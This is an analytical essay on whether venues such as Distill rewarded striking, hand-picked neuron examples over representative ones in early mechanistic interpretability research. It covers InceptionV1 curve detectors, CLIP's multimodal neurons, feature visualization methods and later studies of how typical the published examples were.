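# Publication incentives and striking demonstrations in early mechanistic interpretability

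## What the early field published, and what selected examples can prove

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by reverse-engineering its internal parts. Between 2017 and about 2023, much of it appeared in the web journal Distill, on AI laboratories' own sites and on internet forums. A typical publication was a case study, a detailed and often richly illustrated account of one chosen neuron or a small group of them. Critics have since objected that the field treated its best cases as typical. If they are right, a further question is whether these venues rewarded striking demonstrations more than representative ones.

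### Neuron 3b:379

Most of the early case studies concern InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet challenge. It has around 10,000 neurons arranged in layers, a number that Distill, introducing a series of articles on the network in 2020, considered large but within reach of a group effort. A neuron is one unit of the network. For each patch of an image it outputs a number, its activation, which depends on the neurons in the layer before:

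activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the earlier neurons' activations, the w's are weights the network learned in training, and b is a constant. When the result is above zero, researchers say the neuron fires.

*Curve Detectors*, a 2020 article by Nick Cammarata and colleagues, focuses on unit 379 in the layer "mixed3b" (3b:379). This neuron fires in 11% of cases across the ImageNet photographs, mostly weakly, and responds most strongly to curved lines at one particular angle. That property of the input, a curve at that angle, is the neuron's feature. A direction, meaning a weighted combination of several neurons in the same layer, can also have a feature.

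Researchers have two standard ways of finding out what a neuron responds to. One is to collect dataset examples, which are real images that activate it strongly. Many of the top images for 3b:379 show clocks, so it could be mistaken for a clock detector. The other is feature visualization, which produces an artificial image. As *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Chris Olah and colleagues at Google, explains, researchers start from random noise, calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the activation, adjust the pixels to increase it, and repeat. Without constraints, this tends to produce fine-grained noise that strongly activates the neuron but is meaningless to people, so researchers add constraints, such as shifting or rotating the image slightly at each step. For 3b:379 the result is a curve every time, even when an extra term pushes the images to differ from one another,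 which is evidence against the neuron being a clock detector.

A circuit is a small set of features and the weights connecting them, interpreted as carrying out a computation. The layers before mixed3b contain cruder curve detectors. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows the weights from one of these to a full curve detector of the same orientation. The weights form a five-by-five grid in which the large positive ones trace a curve, so the later neuron becomes more active when the earlier one detects short pieces of curve at successive points along an arc. Early detectors for the opposite orientation connect to the later neuron through negative weights and suppress it.

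Other neurons respond to several unrelated things. Unit 4e:55, in a later layer, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues call these neurons polysemantic. They propose that polysemantic neurons result from superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading features across shared neurons.

Cammarata also drew more than 800 images at random from across the activation range of neuron 3b:379 and sorted them by hand without seeing their activations. This guards against a flattering choice of images but doesn't address the choice of neuron. *Curve Detectors* gives separate reasons for that choice: curves are a modest step beyond the edge detectors that most researchers already accepted, they are easy to draw artificially, and the neurons are only a few layers from the input.

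### Who did the work, and where it appeared

The line of research began at Google with an attempt to visualize how networks process images. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes how the psychedelic pictures of 2015, released with their code as DeepDream, grew into "a small art movement". The techniques behind the pictures led to the 2017 article on individual neurons. By 2020 Olah was at OpenAI, along with his five co-authors on *Zoom In*, the first essay in a Distill series called the Circuits thread.

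According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), researchers from the Circuits thread, which ran from March 2020 to April 2021, then moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in a successor series, the Transformer Circuits thread. The community that grew around this work shared most of its research until mid-2023 on blogs and forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups, or at invite-only workshops, and seldom in academic venues. Some members of the wider AI alignment community argued against publishing at all because the findings might speed up dangerous capabilities, which is a reason for staying out of journals unrelated to avoiding reviewers.

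Other researchers were studying the insides of networks during the same years. Language researchers had their own peer-reviewed workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the inspection of single units back to studies of image and text networks from 2014 to 2016, and describe that work as largely manual and its findings as qualitative. Examining a few neurons by hand was therefore an established practice before Distill.

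### Illustration, existence and prevalence

An author can show a neuron to explain an idea, to prove that something exists, or to support a claim about what is typical. *Zoom In* does all three within a few pages, which makes it a good example for distinguishing them.

Illustration requires the least evidence. The essay introduces its examples as ones that the authors "think are illustrative", and readers new to features need to see one. Choosing the clearest example available is good teaching, as long as no claim about the network depends on that choice.

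An existence claim answers people who doubt that the thing exists, and such doubts were common. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, recalls that parts of the deep learning community were sceptical that networks contained interesting structure at all, so documenting some was a legitimate contribution. *Curve Detectors* has the modest goal of persuading sceptics that "at least curve detectors exist". One sound case is enough, however long it took to find and however many neurons were passed over. But the case has to hold up, because a misread neuron proves nothing. Olah and colleagues therefore list seven separate arguments that the curve detectors really detect curves, including ones based on synthetic drawings and on a version of the circuit with weights set by hand.

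*Zoom In* also makes a different kind of claim, about prevalence. It says that thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons led its authors to believe that the typical neuron, or in some cases the typical direction, is understandable. They may have been right, and few people were better placed to judge. But the essay's worked examples cannot support that claim, however thoroughly the authors tested each one. The support comes from their experience with all the other neurons, which readers largely have to take on trust. A claim about the typical neuron calls for a random sample or systematic coverage, such as the same series' overview of every neuron in the network's first five layers.

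Cherry-picking here means presenting the best examples in a way that lets readers take them as typical. An author can do this without saying anything false. For example, the author may write only that certain neurons exist, and readers may conclude that most neurons are like them.

### The arithmetic of a gallery

Selected examples show little about how common such examples are. Suppose a hypothetical network has 10,000 neurons, and an article displays 12 that are "clear", meaning that a person can say in a phrase what they respond to. The article establishes only that at least 0.12% of the neurons are clear. Twelve clear examples could come from a network in which 2% of the neurons are clear or from one in which 90% are.

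| | 2% clear | 90% clear |
|---|---|---|
| Clear neurons in the whole network | 200 | 9,000 |
| Enough to fill a gallery of 12? | Yes | Yes |
| Average number inspected before finding 12 | 600 | 13 |
| Clear neurons expected in a random 100 | 2 | 90 |

A patient researcher could fill the gallery from either network, so the gallery doesn't show a reader which one it came from. A random sample of 100 neurons would distinguish the two. If 2 of them are clear, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of clear neurons is roughly 0.2% to 7%, which is wide but excludes any network in which most neurons are clear. If 90 are clear, the interval is about 82% to 95%.

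The same pictures can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how the researcher chose the neurons. If the article's 12 neurons had been drawn at random and all 12 had been clear, the 95% interval for the share of clear neurons would start at about 74%. In the network with 2% clear neurons, the chance of such a draw is about 4 in 10²¹. A caption stating how the author picked the neurons can therefore matter more than anything visible in the figure, and so can a count of the failures. If an author reports going through some 600 neurons, in no particular order, to find a dozen clear ones, the reader can estimate that about 2% are clear.

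Random sampling, however, can miss rare things. If exactly 12 neurons in the 10,000 were clear, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 89% of the time, and a researcher might conclude that there were none to find. Someone trying to prove that clear neurons exist is therefore right to look for the best examples.

This calculation is harder to apply to real networks. Judges may disagree about which neurons count as clear. Neurons also come in families. The layer mixed3b alone has ten curve detectors at different orientations, so a gallery of a dozen neurons could document a single discovery. Depth matters too, because a random sample from the early layers supports a conclusion only about those layers. Olah and colleagues note that researchers broadly accepted edge detectors, which form near the input, while many doubted detectors for ears, cars or faces deeper in the network.

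### Paradigms, and what an incentive is

One possible reason a field would publish galleries, even though they establish so little about the typical neuron, is that the field is young. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn held that a mature science works from shared models of good research, which he called paradigms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he thought that before a science has a paradigm, competing schools differ in their procedures, theories and even metaphysical assumptions, and spend much of their energy arguing over fundamentals. This pre-paradigmatic period ends when one school solves a shared problem so impressively that it draws adherents away from the others. *Zoom In* described interpretability as pre-paradigmatic, partly to defend qualitative work.

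If the field is pre-paradigmatic, a striking demonstration has value beyond the facts it reports, because it may win over people who do not yet agree on what counts as a result. Sharkey disputes the label. He says the field took nearly all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older study of neural networks as models of the mind. One of those standards is that finding a single neuron with an interesting role counts as a contribution, as it did for the "Jennifer Aniston" neuron that neuroscientists reported in a human brain in 2005. He grants that the field looks pre-paradigmatic when seen as a branch of machine learning. On either view, a well-chosen neuron was a respectable thing to publish, so researchers needed no perverse incentive to want to publish one.

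A publication incentive is anything that rewards researchers for publishing one kind of result rather than another. The obvious rewards are credit and attention, which often lead to jobs. In a young field, recruits matter too, because a school of thought that attracts students and funders will outgrow its rivals. An incentive can operate without anyone intending it. If people share vivid case studies more widely than dull surveys, newcomers will read more of the case studies and imitate them.

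Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report that rewards of this sort existed. They point to millions of dollars in grants from charities linked to effective altruism, students in search of advisors, and student societies that discussed the subject over free pizza. They also quote Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, who found that people about to start a doctorate were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. This helps explain why established researchers adopted the label, but it is weak evidence about why someone at Google or OpenAI selected a particular neuron several years earlier.

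Showing that an incentive shaped the research itself would take evidence about how researchers chose their examples. A venue's written policy, such as Distill's, can establish what its editors asked for, but not that authors changed their work in response. Authors can say why they picked an example, with the usual limits of self-report. Laboratory records would be better evidence if they listed the neurons that researchers examined and left out. A comparison of the same group's papers in two venues, or before and after a rule change, would be better still. Later tests on random samples can show that the published examples were unusual, but not why the authors chose them. *Curve Detectors* gives convenience and persuasion as reasons for its choice, and adds that it concentrated on one neuron because some of the experiments took a lot of manual labour, but an incentive to impress would have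 led to much the same article.

*Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) cites a 2023 review of the wider explainability literature in which one in three papers relied on anecdotal evidence alone for evaluation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses four language models to rate whether the wording of 186 claims from interpretability research implies stronger causal evidence than the method can supply. Depending on the model, between 34% and 50% of the claims did, and agreement among the models was only moderate. These figures describe research habits but don't explain them. Comparing them across venues, years and career stages would come much closer to measuring an incentive. Nobody appears to have done that for the Distill years, for which the evidence consists of editorial policy, testimony from people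 involved, and what later became of the examples.

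## The journal Distill, 2017 to 2021

Distill's editors left an unusually full record of what they wanted from authors. They published their review criteria and the reviews of accepted articles, and twice wrote at length about what had gone wrong. The record gives less evidence of whether this influenced which neurons researchers chose, partly because the people who ran Distill also wrote much of its interpretability research.

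### Credit for explanations

Chris Olah and Shan Carter, both then at the research group Google Brain, launched Distill in March 2017 with backing from OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research. They thought machine learning researchers who built an interactive diagram, or found a better way to explain a known idea, had nowhere suitable to publish it. In their launch post, *Distill*, Carter and Olah (2017) argued that many significant contributions therefore didn't count as academic work, and that the people who made them missed out on academic support. Distill's front page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, describes researchers writing conventional "proxy papers" about such work to get credit for it, which multiplied the effort.

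The founders responded by creating a real journal, with peer review and a serial number. In a post announcing the launch, steering committee member Nielsen (2017) expected that a Google Scholar listing would help authors receive credit. The founders were therefore trying to create an incentive, but for clear explanations rather than striking examples of neurons.

Distill also published findings that conferences tended to reject. Sam Greydanus published a Distill article on reinforcement learning and described the experience in January 2020. In *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, he said that a deep learning paper was hard to publish without a table showing that its method beat the others, whereas Distill took qualitative results. This mattered a great deal for interpretability, where a finding such as a curve detector doesn't beat any benchmark. Greydanus also advised future authors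 to channel their "sense of wonder" so that readers could share it. This advice is the closest thing in the testimony to a demand for striking demonstrations, but it is one author's impression, and his article wasn't about neurons.

The founders also set up a $10,000 prize for clear work in machine learning. Olah, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jeff Dean of Google, DeepMind and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy supplied the initial $125,000. The prize was legally separate from the journal, and Distill promised not to favor its own papers. Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* explains its $25,000 share partly as a way to meet researchers who write clearly about how these systems work and who might also be open to thinking about the risks of advanced AI. By August 2018 the editors had received 59 submissions, some lecture series many hours long, but had not chosen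 a winner. They admitted to having been perfectionists about judging. Because nobody had won yet, the prize probably had little influence on which neurons people wrote about.

### What reviewers scored

Distill asked its reviewers to judge whether an article advanced the research community's dialogue, communicated outstandingly well, and showed scientific integrity. Integrity required accurate results, a high-level description that matched them, and openness about weaknesses.

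Distill's reviewers filled out a worksheet of eleven questions, each scored from 1 to 5. One question covered the significance of the contribution, and five covered communication (structure, writing, diagram style, diagram impact, and readability). The other five covered support for the claims, discussion of limitations, ease of replication, citations, and overall intellectual honesty, so good diagrams alone could not earn a paper high scores throughout.

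None of the worksheet's eleven questions was about how the author had chosen the examples or how much of the network they covered. A careful reviewer could have raised either point under support for the claims, which included well-designed experiments and fair interpretation, but nothing prompted them to. The worksheet also allowed a narrow scope if the author stated it clearly. That rule suits a claim that something exists, but it would not stop readers from assuming that a chosen neuron was typical.

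These were also the rules of a later Distill. The editors reviewed the earliest articles informally, without a written policy.

### A hundred hours per article

Distill warned authors that writing and illustrating an article often took more than 100 hours. Greydanus estimated that getting from idea to final draft took about twice as long as for a conference paper, and expected the review to take twice as long too. The editors were volunteers with research jobs. In an editorial update, Distill (2018) estimated that mentoring authors could take 20 to 80 hours per article. The editors later wrote that for some early articles they had spent more than 50 hours designing diagrams, improving the writing and shaping how the authors presented the science.

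By August 2018 Distill had published only 12 papers, but they had drawn more than a million unique readers and averaged 23 citations each. The editors considered lowering their standards to publish more but decided against it.

The amount of time an article took probably affected which results people wrote up, though this is an inference, since nobody recorded the articles that authors decided not to write. An author who must put 100 hours into an article has good reason to pick a finding that is finished, easy to draw and interesting to outsiders. A neuron that responds weakly to many different things is a poor candidate, and a list of neurons that the author failed to understand is a worse one. In the 2018 update, the editors raised a related concern that their expectations might lead authors to hold back results until these were very mature, which "may not be the best thing for the field".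 They considered ways to publish early-stage work but changed no policy at that point.

The time required doesn't fully explain the absence of broader counts, however. Writing a 100-hour article on each of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons would take a million hours, or about 500 working years. Looking at each neuron for one minute and noting whether it made sense would take about 167 hours, not much more than the time Distill warned a single article could take. A large team could have produced both a polished case study and a rough count.

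### Editors as authors

In June 2018 the publishing executive Kent Anderson attacked Distill in *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018), a post on the blog The Scholarly Kitchen. He counted 26 authors across ten articles, of whom 21 worked at Google and 12 were editors of the journal. The figure of 12 is misleading because it counts author credits rather than people. Olah had six, Carter had five and Arvind Satyanarayan had one, and Satyanarayan became an editor only after his article appeared. Olah and Carter, both founding editors, still had 11 of the 26 credits. Anderson also found no sign that Distill existed as an organization independent of Google, which owned its web domain, and got no answer when he emailed the editors. He was tempted to dismiss it as a corporate vanity journal, though he liked some of its ideas, including its public reviews.

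Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, replied that The Scholarly Kitchen was largely an advocacy blog for publishing companies and that researchers already took Distill seriously. Both claims may be true, but they don't address the complaint about conflicts of interest.

Distill's editors could take no part in reviewing their own papers. At first they asked members of the steering committee to find an independent editor. From August 2018 they had a formal system for appointing an outside "acting editor" at arm's length from the authors, and Distill would publish that editor's name with the article. This guarded against editors approving their own work, but not against the subtler problem that the same few people defined a good Distill article and wrote many of the examples that newcomers would study.

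The editors gave their fullest reply to complaints about conflicts of interest in 2021, when they closed the journal. They argued that few people wanted to write interactive articles, so the same people naturally became both editors and authors. Each article by an editor took immense effort, they said, and they suspected that for every critic there were many satisfied readers who said nothing. They had turned down several articles by editors purely to avoid the appearance of corruption, even though they thought readers would have valued them. Heavy mentoring made the problem worse, because an editor who spent tens of hours improving someone's article had often earned authorship, but accepting it would create the conflict that critics complained about.

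### Spider-Man in CLIP

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) was one of the last research articles Distill published before it closed, and among its most widely reported. It studied CLIP, which OpenAI had announced two months earlier. CLIP has one network for images and another for text. OpenAI trained them together on captioned pictures from the internet, so that a picture and its caption produce matching outputs. Both of Distill's founders were among the article's eight authors, and three anonymous reviewers assessed it.

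"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" (2021) describes neuron 244 in the final convolutional layer of CLIP's image network, close to its output. The neuron responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, and a picture of the word "spider". The paper calls such neurons multimodal and compares this one with a human neuron that neuroscientists reported in 2005 alongside the "Jennifer Aniston" neuron. The human neuron responded to photographs of the actor Halle Berry, sketches of her, and her written name. By contrast, the neuron chosen for comparison in InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

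The most thorough test was of a neuron for Donald Trump, the only person for whom the team found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. They collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and sorted them by hand. Among images with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% related to Trump. People associated with him, such as Mike Pence, activated it more weakly. Like the test of the curve detector 3b:379, this one covered the whole activation range, and it included images with negative activations. While sorting, the team noticed that four images connected with black and gay rights all had strongly negative activations. Because four images is a small sample, they took the top ten image-search results for each of two search terms, without checking the activations first, and found the same effect.

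The choice of neurons was much less systematic. Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh came across the Spider-Man neuron while looking at dataset examples, and Goh then built a search tool that made others easier to find. The article's large gallery shows selected neurons from four CLIP models. The authors arranged these neurons by hand into families such as regions, emotions, holidays and brands, labeled each one, and illustrated it with whichever type of feature visualization worked best. They disclosed some of this selection, marking a set of machine-generated captions that fit the emotion neurons well as "Cherry picked from a set of 28", but readers cannot tell how well the other captions fit.

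"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" (2021) cautions that the vast majority of the people CLIP can recognize have no neuron of their own and are represented by combinations of neurons. The paper avoids the term "concept neuron", used by some neuroscientists, because it might encourage people to read too much into the findings.

How much of CLIP the team covered depends on how closely they looked:

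| Type of examination | Neurons covered |
|---|---|
| Images and examples posted online, without interpretation | Every neuron in one mid-sized model |
| Automatic check for place names among the five words that activate a neuron most | All of that model's final layer, about 2,560 |
| Judged interpretable or not by the authors | 50 |
| Activation range plotted using hand-sorted images | 3 (Trump, mental illness, East Africa) |

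The 50 neurons are the most relevant evidence of what is typical. Goh and colleagues judged 76% of them interpretable and 18% polysemantic with parts that made sense, and could not interpret the remaining 6%. Their 95% confidence interval for the share of interpretable neurons was 64% to 88%, which supports their statement that a majority of the layer seems interpretable. However, they didn't explain how they drew the sample or what counted as interpretable, they judged the neurons themselves, and the result covers only one layer. Even with these weaknesses, the estimate gives information about typical neurons that a gallery can't, but they reported it in a note.

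### The announcement and the press

OpenAI published its own account, *Multimodal neurons*, alongside the article. It opens with the Halle Berry neuron and then presents the Spider-Man neuron as bearing "a remarkable resemblance" to it. It repeats the article's claim that the majority of neurons are readily interpretable, but leaves out the sample of 50 and its result, as well as the warning that most people have no neuron of their own.

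The announcement reported a failure as well as successes. CLIP could often tell that a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes from which neighbourhood, but despite their best efforts the team never found a San Francisco neuron. They guessed that the information was spread across neurons in some more complicated way. OpenAI also described a neuron that links the Middle East with terrorism and another that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas, so it probably wasn't choosing examples only to flatter its product.

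The "typographic attacks" show most clearly how an example can differ from a typical case. CLIP's neurons respond to written words, so adding text to a picture can change how the model classifies it. The announcement describes fooling CLIP into classifying a dog as a piggy bank by adding dollar signs. In the Distill article, the team tried this attack on 1,000 test images, and it worked 36% of the time. Adding the word "trash" to make CLIP classify an image as a waste container worked 95% of the time. The team had searched for and selected these attacks, so an arbitrary word would probably work less often.

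Judging by four articles, the press paid more attention to the attacks, a vivid failure of CLIP, than to the claim that researchers could now interpret the model. Vice's *Ultra Sophisticated Computer Vision Defeated by Pen and Paper* put the attacks in its headline. Gizmodo described both the Spider-Man neuron and an apple that CLIP mistook for an iPod because of a paper label. HotHardware's *OpenAI's Complex Visual AI System Tripped Up By Stray Text* covered the attacks along with the model's biases. Only The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* put the comparison with the brain in its headline.

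The Spider-Man neuron has remained better known among students. Bau Lab's university course page *Neuron Interpretation* uses it to introduce the article and calls it the authors' canonical example. This one neuron, out of about 2,560, has come to represent the paper, including for people training to do this research.

### Why the editors stopped

On July 2, 2021, four months after the CLIP article, the editors announced a one-year hiatus that they might extend indefinitely. They did extend it, and Distill no longer accepts submissions. Olah, Cammarata, Greydanus and Janelle Tam drafted the statement, *Distill Hiatus* (2021), which is unusually critical of their own project.

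The editors wrote that after four years they no longer believed the theory on which Olah and Carter had founded the journal. They had found that publishing in Distill did little to change how seriously most institutions took an unconventional article, because liberal institutions respected good work wherever it appeared and conservative ones were unmoved even when it appeared in a journal. They had also come to think that people were held back mainly by the effort and the rare combination of scientific and design skills that such articles required, rather than by the lack of a venue. Olah had that combination. In a podcast interview a month later, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he said that he had been neither an exceptional artist nor exceptionally knowledgeable about machine learning, but that for a while he was plausibly the best in the world at the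 two together.

The editors thought that being a journal made their most useful work harder. They wanted to mentor authors, but this was awkward when they also had to accept or reject the article. Their advice also tended to arrive too late, after authors had settled the foundations of the piece. The editors had dropped the formal promise of mentorship in 2018, but each article still took a lot of work, and several volunteers burned out. Reviewing had become slow, and the editors doubted that it was worth the authors' time. They chose not to hand Distill over to others because they felt protective of its character.

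For most papers, the editors now recommended self-publication, in which authors release work on their own or a one-off website without a journal's review. This is faster and lets authors choose the format. The editors also thought it improved incentives, because authors who ask colleagues for comments want the process to move quickly, and the colleagues concentrate on being helpful instead of deciding whether the paper should be published. They acknowledged that journal review can catch errors and get rival groups to respond to each other's criticism, but doubted that it did so efficiently. They suggested concentrating review on controversial or important papers. When they had published discussions of such papers, reviewers had worked far harder than usual.

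This argument for informal review is weaker when a paper relies on selected examples. Authors choose whom to ask for comments, and colleagues who share their sense of what is interesting may not think to ask about the neurons they left out. This is also an inference, and an anonymous reviewer might not ask either. But outsiders could read Distill's reviews to check whether anyone had asked, while they usually can't read colleagues' private comments. Several of the people involved soon self-published on Anthropic's site for its interpretability research.

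### Did Distill create the incentive?

The editors' testimony is evidence against one version of the charge, that researchers chose striking neurons because publishing in Distill would advance their academic careers. If most institutions gave no extra credit for the journal's name, adapting research to suit it would have done little for an author's career. The editors had no obvious reason to understate their influence, since they were admitting that their plan had failed.

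Readership fits the evidence better as a reward. Distill could offer authors a very large one, and nothing in the hiatus statement contradicts that. An article that a general machine learning audience could enjoy would benefit far more from that readership than a table of 10,000 neurons would. We don't know whether authors chose their subjects with that audience in mind. The editors didn't discuss it, as they were explaining why so few people wrote Distill articles.

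The timing also makes it hard to attribute the founders' habits to the journal. Olah had co-authored the post behind the DeepDream pictures in 2015, two years before the launch, so he and Carter more likely built a journal around a taste they already had than acquired the taste from the journal. But Greydanus recalled that the editors spent a lot of time teaching him the skills and ways of thinking that a Distill article needed, so Distill may well have spread to newcomers a style that it didn't originate.

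The effort of making an article is a more general explanation, because it doesn't depend on the journal. If an article takes 100 hours to make, its author has a reason to pick a finding that justifies the work, whoever publishes it. In 2025, Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* still described explanations as good as Distill's as needing time and engineering support that individual researchers often lack, and proposed that authors share reusable components. Moving such articles to a laboratory's own website would remove the reviewers but leave authors with the same reason to be selective about findings.

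The CLIP work also appeared in two places at once, which allows a rare comparison. The Distill article included the sample of 50, the note about cherry-picked captions and the success rates of the attacks. OpenAI's announcement, which no journal reviewed, kept the examples but left out all three. Announcements are meant to be shorter and simpler, so this single pair can't establish that Distill's reviewers caused the difference. But it does make it hard to argue that the journal was the main source of pressure to let the best examples represent the rest.

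## Feature Visualization (2017) and its chosen neurons

The CLIP article's pictures of neurons relied on a technique that Distill had published in November 2017. In *Feature Visualization*, Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert explained how to make vivid images of what the neurons in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) respond to. Other researchers later tested both the images and the choice of neurons, so there is more evidence about cherry-picking for this article than for most early ones.

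### Making an image from noise

InceptionV1 receives a picture as about 150,000 numbers, three colour values for each of 224 × 224 pixels. Its weights stay fixed after training, so a neuron's activation depends only on those numbers. A computer can therefore calculate the gradient, which gives, for each number, how fast the activation would rise if that number increased slightly. Feature visualization changes the image in that direction, over and over:

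new image = old image + step size × gradient

Suppose a neuron's only inputs were two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and its activation was 2x₁ − x₂. Its gradient is (2, −1). If both pixels start at 0.5, the activation is 0.5. A step of size 0.1 along the gradient brightens the first pixel to 0.7 and dims the second to 0.4, which raises the activation to 1.0. In a real network the gradient changes as the image changes, so the computer recalculates it at every step.

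Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used a refined version of this update for most of their images:

1. Choose a target. They usually chose a channel, which is one neuron's detector applied at every position in the image.
2. Fill an image with random noise.
3. Distort it slightly at random. They shifted it by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.
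4. Calculate the gradient through the distorted version and update the image.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the image has had 2,560 updates.

The distortions suppress meaningless noise, which tends to activate the neuron only when its pixels line up exactly, whereas a curve or an eye still activates it after moving a little. The three researchers also described each image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and rescaled the waves so that the updates no longer favoured fine detail. They thought the resulting pictures looked much better but said a fair comparison was hard, because they couldn't tell whether the rescaling only sped up the process or led to different images.

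*Feature Visualization* places the ways of constraining these images on a spectrum, from no constraint, which produces noise, to searching a dataset for real images instead of synthesizing them. In between, blurring the image removes noise but also discourages genuine edges. Using a second network trained to generate realistic pictures gives the most photographic results, but then nobody can be sure which parts came from the network under study. The neuron being visualized still supplies the gradient, so the images aren't arbitrary, but they are legible partly because researchers chose constraints that made them so.

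A single image can also mislead. For unit 143 in the layer mixed4a, the basic method produced an image resembling the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the researchers generated several images at once and also optimized them to differ from one another, some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responded mostly to fur. Photographs that activated the neuron broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. However, optimizing for difference can itself add irrelevant details, and "Feature Visualization" gives stray eyes as an example.

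### What the article claimed

The main argument for generating images instead of using photographs was that optimization separates the causes of a neuron's response from things that merely accompany them. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces in photographs, so photographs that activate a neuron may leave it unclear whether the neuron needs the whole face. Optimization starts from noise and adds what raises the activation, so an image full of eyes without faces would suggest that eyes are enough to activate the neuron.

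Feature Visualization qualified this argument by warning that even a genuine example might show only one side of what a neuron responds to, and that stronger constraints could bring misleading correlations back. It credited photographs with a big advantage in diversity, since researchers can examine ones that activate a neuron to different degrees. It cited one neuron that responded to a mixture of cats, foxes and cars as a reason to doubt that neurons were the right units to study. It concluded that feature visualization alone "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding".

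*Feature Visualization* gives no procedure for choosing the individual neurons it discusses. One caption says that the directions it shows, which are random combinations of neurons, "were hand-picked for interpretability". Readers could still look at the neurons the article doesn't discuss, because its appendix displays every channel in nine successive layers, from 3a to 5b. The appendix's overview highlights a few channels from most layers, such as palm trees, wheels and dogs on leashes in 4c, the layer it recommends as probably the most rewarding place to start. It describes the visualizations in 5b, the last of these layers, as "mostly nonsensical collages".

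Google's blog post announcing *Feature Visualization* left out that warning. It said the team could visualize what every neuron in the network detects, and described an orderly progression from edges through textures and patterns to objects. The method does produce a picture for every neuron, but a reader could easily take the post to mean that every picture makes sense, which the team's appendix contradicts. As with CLIP four years later, the qualifications were in the Distill publication but not in the company's announcement.

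### The cover images and OpenAI Microscope

In April 2020, OpenAI released a much larger public catalogue called Microscope (InfoQ, 2020). It covered every significant neuron in eight vision models that researchers often study, with feature visualizations, photographs that strongly activate each neuron, and plots of responses to families of synthetic images. OpenAI wanted people to be able to check claims about particular neurons, such as that one detects cars by combining a wheel detector with a window detector. Generating the pictures for such a catalogue could take hundreds of GPU hours. Schubert and Olah, two of the 2017 article's three authors, were among the contributors.

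In 2023, as part of a wider critique of the field, the interpretability researcher Stephen Casper used Microscope to argue that the 2017 article's cover images were unrepresentative. He compared these easily described images with arbitrary visualizations from a deep layer of another network, Inception-v4. The Inception-v4 visualizations were much harder to interpret, and Casper, who often works with such images, said they were quite typical.

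This striking contrast has at least three possible explanations. The cover images were selected, they came from a different network, and they covered a range of layers instead of one deep layer. The network matters because researchers had tuned the method mostly on InceptionV1, according to *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023). Depth matters too, as the 2017 appendix had already acknowledged. To isolate the effect of selection, Casper would have needed random neurons from the same layers of InceptionV1. He also didn't count the poor visualizations, so his comparison shows that they are easy to find but not what share of neurons have them.

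### Can people predict what a neuron will do?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Tübingen, had already run a more controlled comparison in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They tested whether the pictures helped people predict how channels in InceptionV1 would respond. Participants saw nine reference images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it as little as possible. They then had to say which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, activated the channel more strongly. The reference images were visualizations made by the 2017 method in some trials and photographs in others.

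In the first experiment, ten people familiar with this type of network answered questions about 45 channels. They were right 82% of the time with visualizations and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with visualizations, though the team had included photographs only as a simple baseline. A second experiment had 23 participants and 80 channels. With the same number of reference images, accuracy was 72% for visualizations and 91% for photographs. Laypeople did about as well as experts.

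The first experiment also tested the effect of hand-picking. The team drew 36 of the 45 channels at random and chose the other nine for being easy to interpret, mostly from the picks in the 2017 appendix. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked channels, but the difference wasn't statistically significant with either visualizations or photographs. Borowski and colleagues concluded that hand-picking was a minor issue. This is evidence against the strongest cherry-picking charge, that the displayed neurons are interpretable and the rest can't be interpreted. But with only nine hand-picked channels and ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

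The experiment also set an easier task than explaining a neuron, because people can match a photograph to a set of pictures by colour or texture without being able to say what the pictures have in common. The team were often surprised that participants had found the right answer and couldn't explain how. A channel could therefore score well in this experiment and still fail the test used in the hypothetical gallery of 12, where a person had to say in a phrase what each neuron responded to.

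One objection to the main result is that photographs had an unfair advantage, because the questions were also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that the point of explaining such a network is to understand how it handles natural images. This seems right for most purposes, although it leaves open whether visualizations would be better for predicting responses to unusual inputs. The team also found that the synthetic images activated channels about ten times as strongly as the best photographs. When they stopped the optimization early, at the activation level photographs reach, the images showed hardly anything meaningful. Recognizable content seems to appear only at activations far above those photographs produce.

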